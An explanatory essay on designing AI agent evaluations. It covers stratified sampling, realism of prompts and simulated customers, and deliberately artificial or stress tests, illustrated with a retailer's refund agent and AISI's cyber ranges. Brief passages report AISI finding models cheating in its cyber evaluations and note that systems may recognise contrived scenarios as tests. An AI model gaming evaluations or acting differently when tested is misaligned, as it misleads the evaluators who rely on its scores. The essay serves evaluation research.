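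Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *JobBench* to test agents on work that people would like to hand over to AI. They started from WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. They kept occupations and duties with an average rating above 3 out of 5, and built 130 tasks across 35 occupations. Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against reference material, so in one task the agent has to compare water-quality records from different years and identify the communities at high risk.

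Sun and colleagues wanted *Agents' Last Exam* to cover economically valuable work. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark, which spans 55 fields, and the projects they submitted had taken them days or weeks. Sun and colleagues grouped occupations that use similar software and left out those whose main work isn't digital, but they didn't rank industries by value.

Tasks also had to have results that a program could check wherever possible. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is unsuitable because it has no single target, but reproducing an existing game is acceptable. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a page for contributors, excludes open-ended work with unlimited valid results. The benchmark therefore contains long, realistic projects but shares the bias against fuzzy ones.

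The same difference would appear at the retailer. Its clerks might most want the agent to copy order numbers between two systems, while the finance manager cares about disputed requests because they cost so much. A sample of the tasks the clerks want to hand over could show whether the agent would make their jobs more pleasant, but it would be a poor guide to the monthly loss.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Li and colleagues also ranked occupations by total wages. After drafting the tasks, they ran several agents on each and kept only those where the agents, between them, satisfied more than 90% of the grading rubrics. This helps remove faulty tasks, but it also removes sound ones that no agent can do yet, so JobBench can't show how much of the work people want to hand over is still too hard for agents. Li and colleagues strongly advise against using it to decide whether AI can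 replace workers.

The overall pass rate on *Agents' Last Exam* depends on how many tasks the designers put in each difficulty tier, so it doesn't estimate the share of professional work that agents could do. In the paper's results from June 2026, the best combination of model and scaffold passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of those in the easiest tier, 22.7% in a tier designed to cover all 55 fields, and none in the hardest.

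### Dividing 400 tasks among the strata

Suppose the American branch can run 400 test requests. Sampling in proportion to the monthly mix gives 280 routine requests, 100 that need judgement and 20 disputed ones.

Agent A succeeds on 40% of the 20 disputed requests. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from 18% to 62%, which is too wide to be much use. If the branch instead divides the 400 tasks equally, it gets about 133 disputed requests, and the standard error falls to about 4 points.

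| | Proportional sample | Equal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed requests tested | 20 | 133 |
| Standard error of A's success rate on them | 11 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of A's overall success rate | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error of A's monthly loss | $17,600 | $8,600 |

Equal sampling makes the overall success rate very slightly less precise, because the branch tests fewer routine requests. But it halves the uncertainty about the monthly loss, most of which comes from disputes. With 500 disputes a month at $300 per error, each percentage point of success on disputes changes the loss by $1,500, so misjudging that success rate by 11 points shifts the estimated loss by more than $16,000.

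The difference could affect which agent the branch prefers. Agent B's monthly loss is $42,600 lower than A's. If we treat the two agents' errors as independent, the standard error of that $42,600 gap is about $24,000 with proportional sampling and $12,000 with equal sampling. B's advantage could plausibly be due to luck with proportional sampling, but this is implausible with equal sampling.

The branch then has to correct for the oversampling when it calculates overall results. A's plain average on the equal sample would be about 72%, because disputed requests make up a third of the test. Weighting each success rate by its stratum's real share of requests gives 0.70 × 96% + 0.25 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 89.2%.

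*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests this approach in a simulation of a language model that labels text by topic. The researchers drew 60 observations from each of ten strata in a population of 400,000, then weighted the results to match the population. The variance of recall, the share of relevant cases that the model finds, was a little over a third of what it was with simple random sampling.

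Equal sampling isn't always best. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) calls equal sampling the standard design when every stratum needs similar precision, citing a 1977 textbook by William Cochran. To estimate A's monthly loss as precisely as possible, the branch would instead test about 68 routine requests, 149 that need judgement and 183 disputed ones. But the branch would have to know the success rates already to calculate this split, which would reduce the standard error only from $8,600 to about $8,000.

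*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) uses a compromise for tests of phone-operating agents. It gives every stratum a minimum number of tasks and divides the rest in proportion to stratum size. With a minimum of 60, the branch would test 214 routine requests, 115 that need judgement and 71 disputed ones. The standard error for the disputed requests would be about 6 percentage points.

Using too many strata can leave too few tasks in each. *CoEval* (2026) describes a method that divides tasks by every combination of chosen attributes and guarantees the same minimum number of tasks for each combination, so that common cases don't crowd out rare ones. If the branch combined its three kinds of request with four channels and five types of product, it would have 60 strata and could guarantee only six tasks in each.

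Weighting also makes a test reusable when the mix of requests changes. If disputes rise to 10% of requests after Christmas and routine ones fall to 65%, the branch can calculate that A's expected success rate becomes 86.4% without running a new test. This assumes that disputes in January are about as hard as the ones it tested. Weights can also correct a sample after the fact. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different styles, but the rewriting failed more often for hard questions, so the paper grouped the questions by difficulty and used weights to restore the original mix.

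Weighting can't make up for a stratum with no tasks. If the branch includes no telephone disputes in its test, it has no success rate to multiply by their share, and it can draw conclusions only about requests that arrive by chat.

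## Deciding which features of the setting must be realistic

The American branch's sample determines which 400 requests the agent will face, but not what form they take. The request about the cracked kettle could be a tidy paragraph with the order number and delivery date, or "kettle broken, want my money" from a customer with eleven orders on her account. Reproducing every kind of disorder would take a lot of work, and no test can be realistic in every respect, so the branch needs to find out which kinds would change its conclusion.

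### The features a designer can set

| Feature | Clean version | Realistic version | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Complete, polite sentences | Messages as customers type them | Stimuli |
| Completeness | Order number, date and fault all given | "kettle broken, want my money" | Stimuli |
| Irrelevant material | One order on the account | Eleven orders, two of them for kettles | Stimuli |
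| Exchange with the user | One message, one decision | A customer who answers questions, sometimes wrongly | Stimuli and response |
| Tools | One lookup that always works | The shop's own system, which sometimes times out | Response |
| Time | No limit | The customer leaves after five minutes | Context |
| Other people | The agent decides alone | The warehouse has to confirm a return | Context |
| Consequences | No money moves | A wrong payment leaves the account | Context |

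The last column follows the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, who in 2001 divided ecological validity into three dimensions: context (the study's setting), stimuli (what participants see and hear), and response (what they have to do). A study can be lifelike in one dimension and artificial in the other two.

Sorting the features this way helps a designer notice when a test makes only one kind realistic. If the branch took genuine messages from its logs and had the agent choose between "approve" and "refuse", the stimuli would be real but the response would not, because a clerk also has to find the order, ask for a photograph and send the money to the right card. The sorting is rough, since some stimuli depend on the agent's responses, such as a customer's answer to a question the agent asked.

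### Testing one feature at a time

To find out whether a feature matters, the branch can make two versions of the same requests that differ only in that feature, run every candidate agent on both, and check whether the scores, the ranking or the decision changes.

Suppose two new agents, C and D, succeed on 80% and 75% of clean requests. The branch then repeats the same requests with clutter added to each account, such as old orders and half-finished notes.

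| | C | D | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean requests | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| With disorder, first case | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| With disorder, second case | 55% | 68% | −13 points |

In the first case, the clean test ranks the agents correctly but overstates both success rates by 10 points. If that gap is stable, the branch can keep using the cheap clean test and subtract 10 from each score. In the second case, the clean test overstates both success rates and ranks the agents in the wrong order. No single correction would fix both scores, because C loses 25 points and D loses only 7.

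The threshold also affects whether the decision changes. Suppose the branch will use the better agent as long as it succeeds on at least 60% of requests. In the first case, it chooses C with either version. In the second, it chooses C based on the clean scores, but C succeeds on fewer than 60% of requests in practice, while D would have met the threshold. If the threshold were 90%, the branch would reject both agents with either version, so it would have no reason to pay to add the disorder.

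Using the same requests in both versions makes the comparison more precise. Say C gets 160 of 200 clean requests right and 140 of the same requests right when they are disordered, with its answers changing from right to wrong on 30 requests and from wrong to right on 10. The standard error of the 10-point drop is √(40 − 20²/200) / 200, or about 3.1 points. With a different 200 requests for each version, it would be 4.3 points.

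Changes in ranking are harder to detect because the branch has to compare C's drop with D's. If the two drops are independent and equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4.4 points. The branch would easily detect an 18-point difference like the one in the second case, but would probably miss a 4-point one. A small measured effect doesn't show that a feature is harmless, so the branch should check whether the margin of error includes an effect large enough to change its decision.

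The two versions must also have the same correct answer, or the changed version needs a new answer key. If the branch deletes the delivery date from a message and the agent can't look it up, the agent should ask for it. A scorer that checks for a payment would count that question as an error.

Only some features are easy to vary in this way. A developer could add a time limit or a faulty lookup tool in an afternoon, but would have to run a trial in the shop to learn what difference real consequences make.

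### How much the request says

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduces OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, reports an experiment that changed only how much detail the prompts gave. The shortened prompts averaged 42% of the original length and left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out the context. This suggests that full prompts overstate how well a model would do with a typical vague request. Because the experiment tested only GPT-5, it can't show whether full prompts also rank models in the wrong order.

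A later experiment on coding agents tested both. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor SWE-bench Pro come from reports on public software projects, and these reports tend to be long and carefully written. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared the benchmark problems with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the benchmark problems.

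Kim and colleagues then took 381 of the benchmark problems and had a language model sort each sentence by the kind of information it gave, such as the desired behaviour or the steps to reproduce the fault. The model also rewrote the text in the casual, commanding style of the real requests. This let them remove one kind of information at a time without changing the underlying task or the hidden tests.

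All seven models solved fewer problems when the requests matched the real ones. The drops ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and averaged 6.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro still ranked first and the bottom three kept their places, but MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing two models that had scored within about a point of it. One of those, Qwen3.7 Plus, costs roughly two and a half times as much per task as MiMo. The original benchmark was therefore good enough for picking the best of the seven, but it could have led a buyer choosing between MiMo and Qwen to pay more for no measurable benefit.

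Kim and colleagues also tested which features caused the drop, using four of the models. Changing only the style made no difference on average for bug fixes and lowered scores by 1.8 points for requests for new features, which was not statistically significant. On bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, software environment details and other extra information together lowered scores by 1.8 points. Removing the statement of what the program should have done lowered them by a further 8.0 points. Yet only 5.4% of real bug-fix requests contained such a statement, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmark.

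If a designer had copied the users' slang and typing habits but kept all the information, the requests would have looked real, but the scores would still have been too high. For this kind of task, the requests mainly need to match real ones in how much information they include.

But part of the 8-point loss may come from the scorer. SWE-bench Pro gives agents a list of requirements describing the behaviour that its hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged that list into the problem description before removing information, so an agent with a bare request may have written a reasonable fix that the tests rejected. A real user who never specified the behaviour might have accepted that fix. The experiment also left out the strongest coding models, and the agents couldn't ask questions.

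An evaluator can vary the strictness of the scorer without changing the rest of the setting. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports how 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified scored under stronger tests. An agent from Sonar running Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 75.0% to 64.2%, but rose from eighth place to second because others fell further. A simpler agent running Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had been less than a point behind it under the original tests, dropped from 74.2% to 56.8% and from 15th place to 22nd.

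### Instructions spread over several turns

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether this affects model performance, using 600 instructions from existing benchmarks of six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and writing summaries. It presented each instruction in three ways: in its original form, as a list of pieces in a single message, and as a conversation in which a simulated user gave at most one of those pieces per turn.

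If models did badly in the conversation because splitting the instruction had garbled it, they would also do badly with the list. They scored 95.1% as well with the list as with the original instruction. In the conversation, their performance fell by 39% on average, and all 15 models did worse on every task they attempted.

Spreading the instruction over a conversation reversed some rankings. One of the tasks, turning a user's request into calls to software tools, is much like what a refund agent does. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 on it with the full instruction, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.0. When the instruction arrived in pieces, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 36.3 and Llama only to 71.0. A shop that chose between them using single complete messages would have picked the model that did far worse in conversation.

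Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times and compared each model's good runs with its bad ones. Scores in the good runs fell by 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess the missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick to it. The branch would therefore need to run each conversation several times, because a single run might be one of the good ones.

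A designer can detect this unreliability without copying the exact length of real conversations. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, Laban and Hayashi split each instruction into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight. Two pieces were enough to make both models unreliable, and using more made little difference.

Their simulated user was simpler than a person, since it never wandered off the subject and always had the missing information ready. They think real conversations would probably be harder. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% is a poor estimate of what a current model would lose. The drop is still a strong reason for the branch to include follow-up messages in its own test.

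### Simulated customers and real ones

Most evaluators who include follow-up messages use a language model to write them. Two groups have checked what happens when people write them instead. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on the benchmark's 165 tasks, first with 451 people playing the customer and then with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

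The simulators made the agent's job easier by putting more details into each message and rarely pushing back. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble in following the role-play instructions.

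Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that the choice of simulator also affects the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could gain almost 9 points by changing the simulator alone.

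They also had people play the customer in 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%. With American participants it averaged 45.2%, but there were larger differences within groups of tasks, which partly cancelled in the average. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that second gap comes from how the tasks were selected, since a success rate of 0% could only stay the same or rise.

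These experiments are strong evidence that testing with simulated customers gives an inaccurate measure of an agent's level of performance. They are much weaker evidence about how agents rank, because each group compared people and simulators using only one agent. The people were also only pretending to be customers, and someone with no money at stake in a kettle refund may give up sooner or argue less than a real customer would.

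Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For the branch, 60 conversations with people would give a standard error of about 6 points. That would probably be enough to detect a 14-point gap, the largest Zhou and colleagues found, but not a 5-point gap. Tuning the simulator instead would be difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

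People's verdicts can also differ from the benchmark's scores. In 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, the person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded. The scorer may still have been right, since a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids may be happy.

### Messier tasks

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR scored tasks from two of its collections on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or limited the agent's resources. The tasks were mostly in software and machine learning, and agents performed much worse on the messier ones.

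This evidence is weaker than a test that changes only one feature, because METR compared different tasks. According to a later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the messier tasks also tended to be longer, and agents do worse on long tasks anyway. Even after allowing for length, messy tasks might be harder for reasons other than their messiness. Two contractors and a researcher assigned the labels, and METR had picked factors that seemed to trouble the models of the time. METR warns that this choice probably exaggerates the relationship between messiness and performance, and that a correction based on these factors may not suit much older or newer models.

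METR wanted to know how fast AI systems were improving, and it found a similar trend in subsets of tasks filtered by messiness. A clean test can track the rate of improvement if clean and messy scores rise at about the same pace. But it is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular job today. METR acknowledges this in the notes to its regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it calls its tasks "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour.

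The branch could get better evidence by making its existing requests messier. For example, it might take 100 accounts with one order each, add ten old orders to every account, and see how often the agent refunds the wrong kettle.

### Three benchmarks of paid work

Published benchmarks combine these features in different ways. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, which are all meant to measure how well AI systems do work that people are paid to do.

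| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Design, video, audio and other multimedia |
| Origin | Devised by experts | Devised by experts, then made harder for models | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
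| Instructions | One complete prompt | One complete prompt | One complete prompt |
| Irrelevant files | No | Yes, many | No |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scoring | Experts compare the result with a person's | A model checks it against a rubric | Experts compare the result with a person's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% (wins and ties) | 30% | 4% |

The scores are from February 2026, and newer models have probably raised them. The benchmarks differ in nearly every row of the table, so the scores of 74%, 30% and 4% don't isolate the effect of increasing realism. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from real projects, longer work or the need to produce video.

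None of the three is the most realistic overall. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects, but only ones whose results a grader could judge by looking or listening. APEX-Agents uses invented tasks but is the only one that includes clutter. Leaving out clutter matters less for freelance work than for the office jobs in GDPval, because a freelancer usually receives a short brief and a few files.

All three leave out the exchange with a client or a manager. The agent gets one prompt, works alone and hands in one set of results. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts and when Laban and Hayashi spread instructions over several turns, so this omission probably makes the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use.

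The tools agents are given probably lower some scores. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, won't run on the Linux desktop that one of the Remote Labor Index's scaffolds provides, so agents have to use less capable substitutes that few professional designers would choose. At first the agents also had very little software and only an hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average. The builders have since improved both, but even then Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%. APEX-Agents gives its agents 79 tools, many of which just wrap ordinary Python libraries that the models probably already know how to use. Brand and Burnham suspect that agents would do better with a simpler coding scaffold, but they didn't test this.

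Patwardhan and colleagues tested a change of this kind. They gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work thoroughly, including by converting its documents to images and looking at them. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human professional's 5 percentage points more often. An employer who used GPT-5 regularly would soon have written such a prompt, so the score without it reflects a careless setup that few employers would keep.

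A benchmark can therefore overstate a system's ability in one respect and understate it in another, and the errors may not cancel. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems to become more useful as scores rise, mainly because people will delegate more self-contained tasks to them. But they don't think even very high scores would show that AI systems could do whole jobs. GDPval's complete prompts are fairly realistic for someone who wants to delegate a well-defined report. An employer who wants to replace the person who decides which reports to write would learn little from any of the three benchmarks.

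### Features that act together

Testing features one at a time can miss the harm they do in combination. Suppose a vague message lowers agent C's success rate by only 2 points, because C asks a question and usually gets an answer. An impatient customer lowers it by only 3, because C rarely needs to ask anything when the message is complete. Together they might lower it by 20, because the customer leaves before answering C's question. If the branch tested each feature separately, it would find both effects small and leave both features out.

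Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded less often with American participants who spoke African American Vernacular English than with those who spoke Standard American English, and that the gap grew with the participants' age.

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
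| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |

Averaging the two dialects gives about 45%, 46% and 43% for the three age groups. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would conclude that age hardly matters, and would miss how badly the agent served one group of older customers. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, so the exact size of its gap is uncertain.

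Other effects don't seem to depend much on their surroundings. Kim and colleagues checked whether stating the desired behaviour still helped when the request contained different combinations of other information. The estimated effect was positive in every combination they tried, though its size varied.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Eight features with two settings each make 256 versions of the test, so running 200 requests on each version would take 51,200 runs per agent. Testing a clean version and eight versions that each change one feature would take 1,800. A fractional factorial design is a compromise between the two. With 16 well-chosen versions, or 3,200 runs, the branch could estimate the effect of each feature without distortion from interactions between pairs of features, provided that no three features interact. The branch could detect that some pairs interact,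 but could not always identify which ones.

A check that takes less work is to run one version with every feature as realistic as the branch can manage. If the separate drops add up to 9 points but the agent's score drops 21 in this version, some combination of features accounts for the other 12. The combined drop can also be smaller than the sum of the separate drops, because an agent can fail a request only once, even if it has two reasons to fail.

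The branch could then start from the realistic version and clean up one feature at a time. This measures each feature's effect when the others are present, as they will be in the shop. If adding the order number to every message raises C's success rate by 15 points, the branch should leave the number out wherever real customers do. If correcting the spelling changes neither the scores nor the choice of agent, the branch can use the corrected messages.

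## When a deliberately artificial test serves the purpose better

An artificial test sometimes answers the question better, so it can be worth leaving out a realistic feature even if it would be easy to include and would change the scores. Psychologists argued about this for decades because critics often dismissed their laboratory experiments as too unlike ordinary life to be informative.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

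The psychologist Douglas Mook replied to those critics in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that many experimenters never meant to generalise from the laboratory to daily life. Some want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does. Others are testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. An artificial setting can even strengthen a conclusion, because an effect that appears under conditions that should prevent it is probably strong.

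One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant rhesus monkeys. *Nature of love* (Harlow, 1958) challenged the theory that infants love their mothers because they associate them with relief from hunger, thirst and pain. Harlow took infants from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Both were heated, had faces and supported the infant's body, so they differed only in how they felt. According to the theory, the infants should have become attached to whichever mother fed them. But a Macmillan psychology textbook reports that they preferred the cloth mother even when the wire one held the bottle.

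The result counts against the theory even though no wild monkey has a wire mother, because the theory's prediction for this situation was wrong. A more natural experiment would have worked less well, because a real mother provides food and contact together.

The preference for a cloth mother doesn't by itself show how wild infants behave. In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) also claimed that the bond with a cloth mother was essentially the same as the bond with a real one. He needed more evidence for that, so he compared his monkeys with infants raised by their real mothers. Those infants also clung to their mothers for hours a day and ran to them when frightened.

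Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, agreed with Mook's conclusion but thought Mook might be conceding too much by saying that results need not generalise. Chow argued that testing a theory can require artificial observations. In his example, somebody finds a freeway wet and wonders whether it rained or a person washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet freeway more than wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree do. But Chow says that both explanations fit the wet streets equally well, whereas rain explains the leaves much better than washing does. The more closely new evidence resembles the original observation, the more likely it is to fit both theories.

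The leaves are useful evidence because the two explanations predict different things about them. Being unlike the freeway isn't enough, since a wet kettle is also unlike the freeway but wouldn't help us choose between the explanations.

The retailer's American branch could use the same reasoning. Suppose an agent approves nearly all genuine requests. It may be checking that each order exists, or it may believe any confident, detailed message. Ordinary requests can't show which, because nearly everyone who writes in has placed an order. The branch could test this by sending a confident, detailed message about an order that doesn't exist. If the agent pays, it isn't checking reliably, even if no real customer has ever sent such a message.

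In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) defended laboratory studies of memory by asking readers to imagine physics without vacuums or chemistry without test tubes. The comparison works for questions about how something functions, but somebody who wants to know how long a feather takes to fall in a garden shouldn't measure it in a vacuum.

### Artificial tests of machines

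Testing a single component removes other possible causes of failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses both narrow cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a failed network attack can't show whether the model lacks cyber skills or can't keep a long plan going. The narrow tasks help distinguish between the two. Irregular recommends mixing tests of different scope in most cases.

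The branch could give its agent the order, the delivery date and the policy, and ask only for a decision. An agent that fails this test probably can't apply the policy, but one that passes might still be unable to find the right order. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of three steps right (finding the order, making the decision and sending the payment), and failures are independent, it would settle only about 86% of requests correctly.

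Paired cases differ in one detail and show whether a decision depends on it. If the policy allows 30 days, the branch might send each request twice, with the kettle delivered 30 days ago in one version and 31 in the other. Suppose 3% of real requests arrive late. An agent that ignores the deadline but is otherwise correct would decide 97% of a random sample correctly, but only half of the paired cases. The pairs expose the fault, but the 50% score doesn't measure how often the agent would be wrong in the shop.

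Stress tests create rare conditions on purpose, because a random sample would usually miss them. Suppose the payment system fails halfway through one request in 5,000. If the branch causes 200 such failures in a test and the agent pays twice in 30 of them, the branch can conclude that the agent pays twice in roughly 15% of these failures. To judge whether double payments are a serious problem, the branch also needs to know how often the failures happen. At 120,000 requests a year, there would be about 24 failures and three or four double payments.

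Puzzles can be even further from ordinary work. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, places a system in small abstract games without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by acting. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge, which makes it harder to succeed just by remembering facts. A high score is evidence that the system, with its scaffold, can discover unfamiliar rules in games of this kind. It doesn't show that the system could learn a shop's unwritten customs from colleagues. A low score wouldn't rule out using the system to handle refunds, since the shop can give it the refund policy.

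Irregular suggests a smaller artificial change for a similar reason. Evaluators can vary some details at random to check whether a system has found a general solution or memorised one. But they need to vary enough, because models can sometimes work out how the details were changed.

### The direction of error

An evaluator who can't match the difficulty of the target setting can often choose whether to make the test harder or easier than that setting. Departures from reality should make the test harder if the goal is to show that a system can do something, and easier if the goal is to show that it can't.

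| | The system passes | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test harder than the target setting | It can probably do the real task | Undecided |
| Test easier than the target setting | Undecided | It probably can't do the real task |

To show that its agent can understand customers, the branch could test it on messages more garbled than any that customers send. If the branch wants to show that people can't talk the agent into paying for an order that doesn't exist, it should make the trick easier than it would be in the shop, for example by showing testers the agent's instructions and letting them try as often as they like.

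The rule also applies to error rates. If the agent gets 4% of requests wrong in a harder test, its real error rate is probably below the retailer's 5% threshold. If it gets 7% wrong, the real rate could be above or below 5%, and the retailer needs a more realistic test to find out.

Difficulty here means difficulty for the system, which evaluators can easily misjudge. Eleven orders on an account may confuse a clerk but not an agent. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. An evaluator who claims that a departure from realism makes the test harder should therefore check, for example by running some tasks with and without it.

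Passing a hard test also shows an ability only if the system used that ability to pass. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. One success may be enough to show that a system is dangerous, but a buyer may need more evidence than that. If the test is of how a system chooses to behave, the system may also recognise a contrived scenario as a test.

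### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's network tests depart from realism in both directions, which limits what their results can support. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

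The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have. The test also didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. These differences from a real company network all made the test easier. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself, once somebody had given it access to the network. It drew no firm conclusion about well-defended systems.

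That was the right place to stop. Many weakly defended companies have nobody watching their network, so a test without defenders is close to reality for them, but far from it for a bank with a security team.

Mythos Preview didn't complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems. AISI didn't infer that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computing parts of the network. AISI had also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and results were still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better, so the limit made the test less suitable for showing that the model couldn't do something.

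AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anyone who had relied on the April failure to rule out the danger would have had to reconsider within weeks.

For its narrow tasks, AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this understates what models can do. Without this limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results can't show what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve. The comparison also depends on the limit chosen, because AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

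AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder simulation, Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted attack route. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

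This test departed from reality in both directions:

- **Easier:** Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. One set of Windows protections was off, the software lacked recent security updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- **Harder:** The models had no human help, and AISI thinks that better scaffolds or bigger budgets could improve the results. The network also had none of the neglected old systems that often make real companies easier to attack.

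AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. That is appropriate for finding out what the models can do, but it makes the test easier than the task a member of the public would face with the released version.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable if it means that the models could do more in the same simulation with more resources. The findings aren't necessarily a floor for attacks on companies with security staff, because the simulation had none, which made the test easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade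 a capable security team. He still urged organisations to act, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The configuration mistake matters more than its size might suggest because it gave the models an accidental advantage. AISI wanted to find out whether models could break into a hardened network, and the advantage weakens the evidence that they can. Running the test again without the mistake would show by how much.

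### Medical simulators

Realistic patient simulators can cost nearly six figures, so medical schools have a practical reason to ask whether the realism is worth the money. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators with simpler ones. The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex work such as resuscitation, and they measured how well people performed afterwards.

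Training on either kind of simulator was consistently better than no training. Nearly all the studies found no statistically significant advantage for the realistic simulators, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%. Differences this small suggest that the extra realism helped little, whereas a lack of statistical significance alone could just mean that a study was small.

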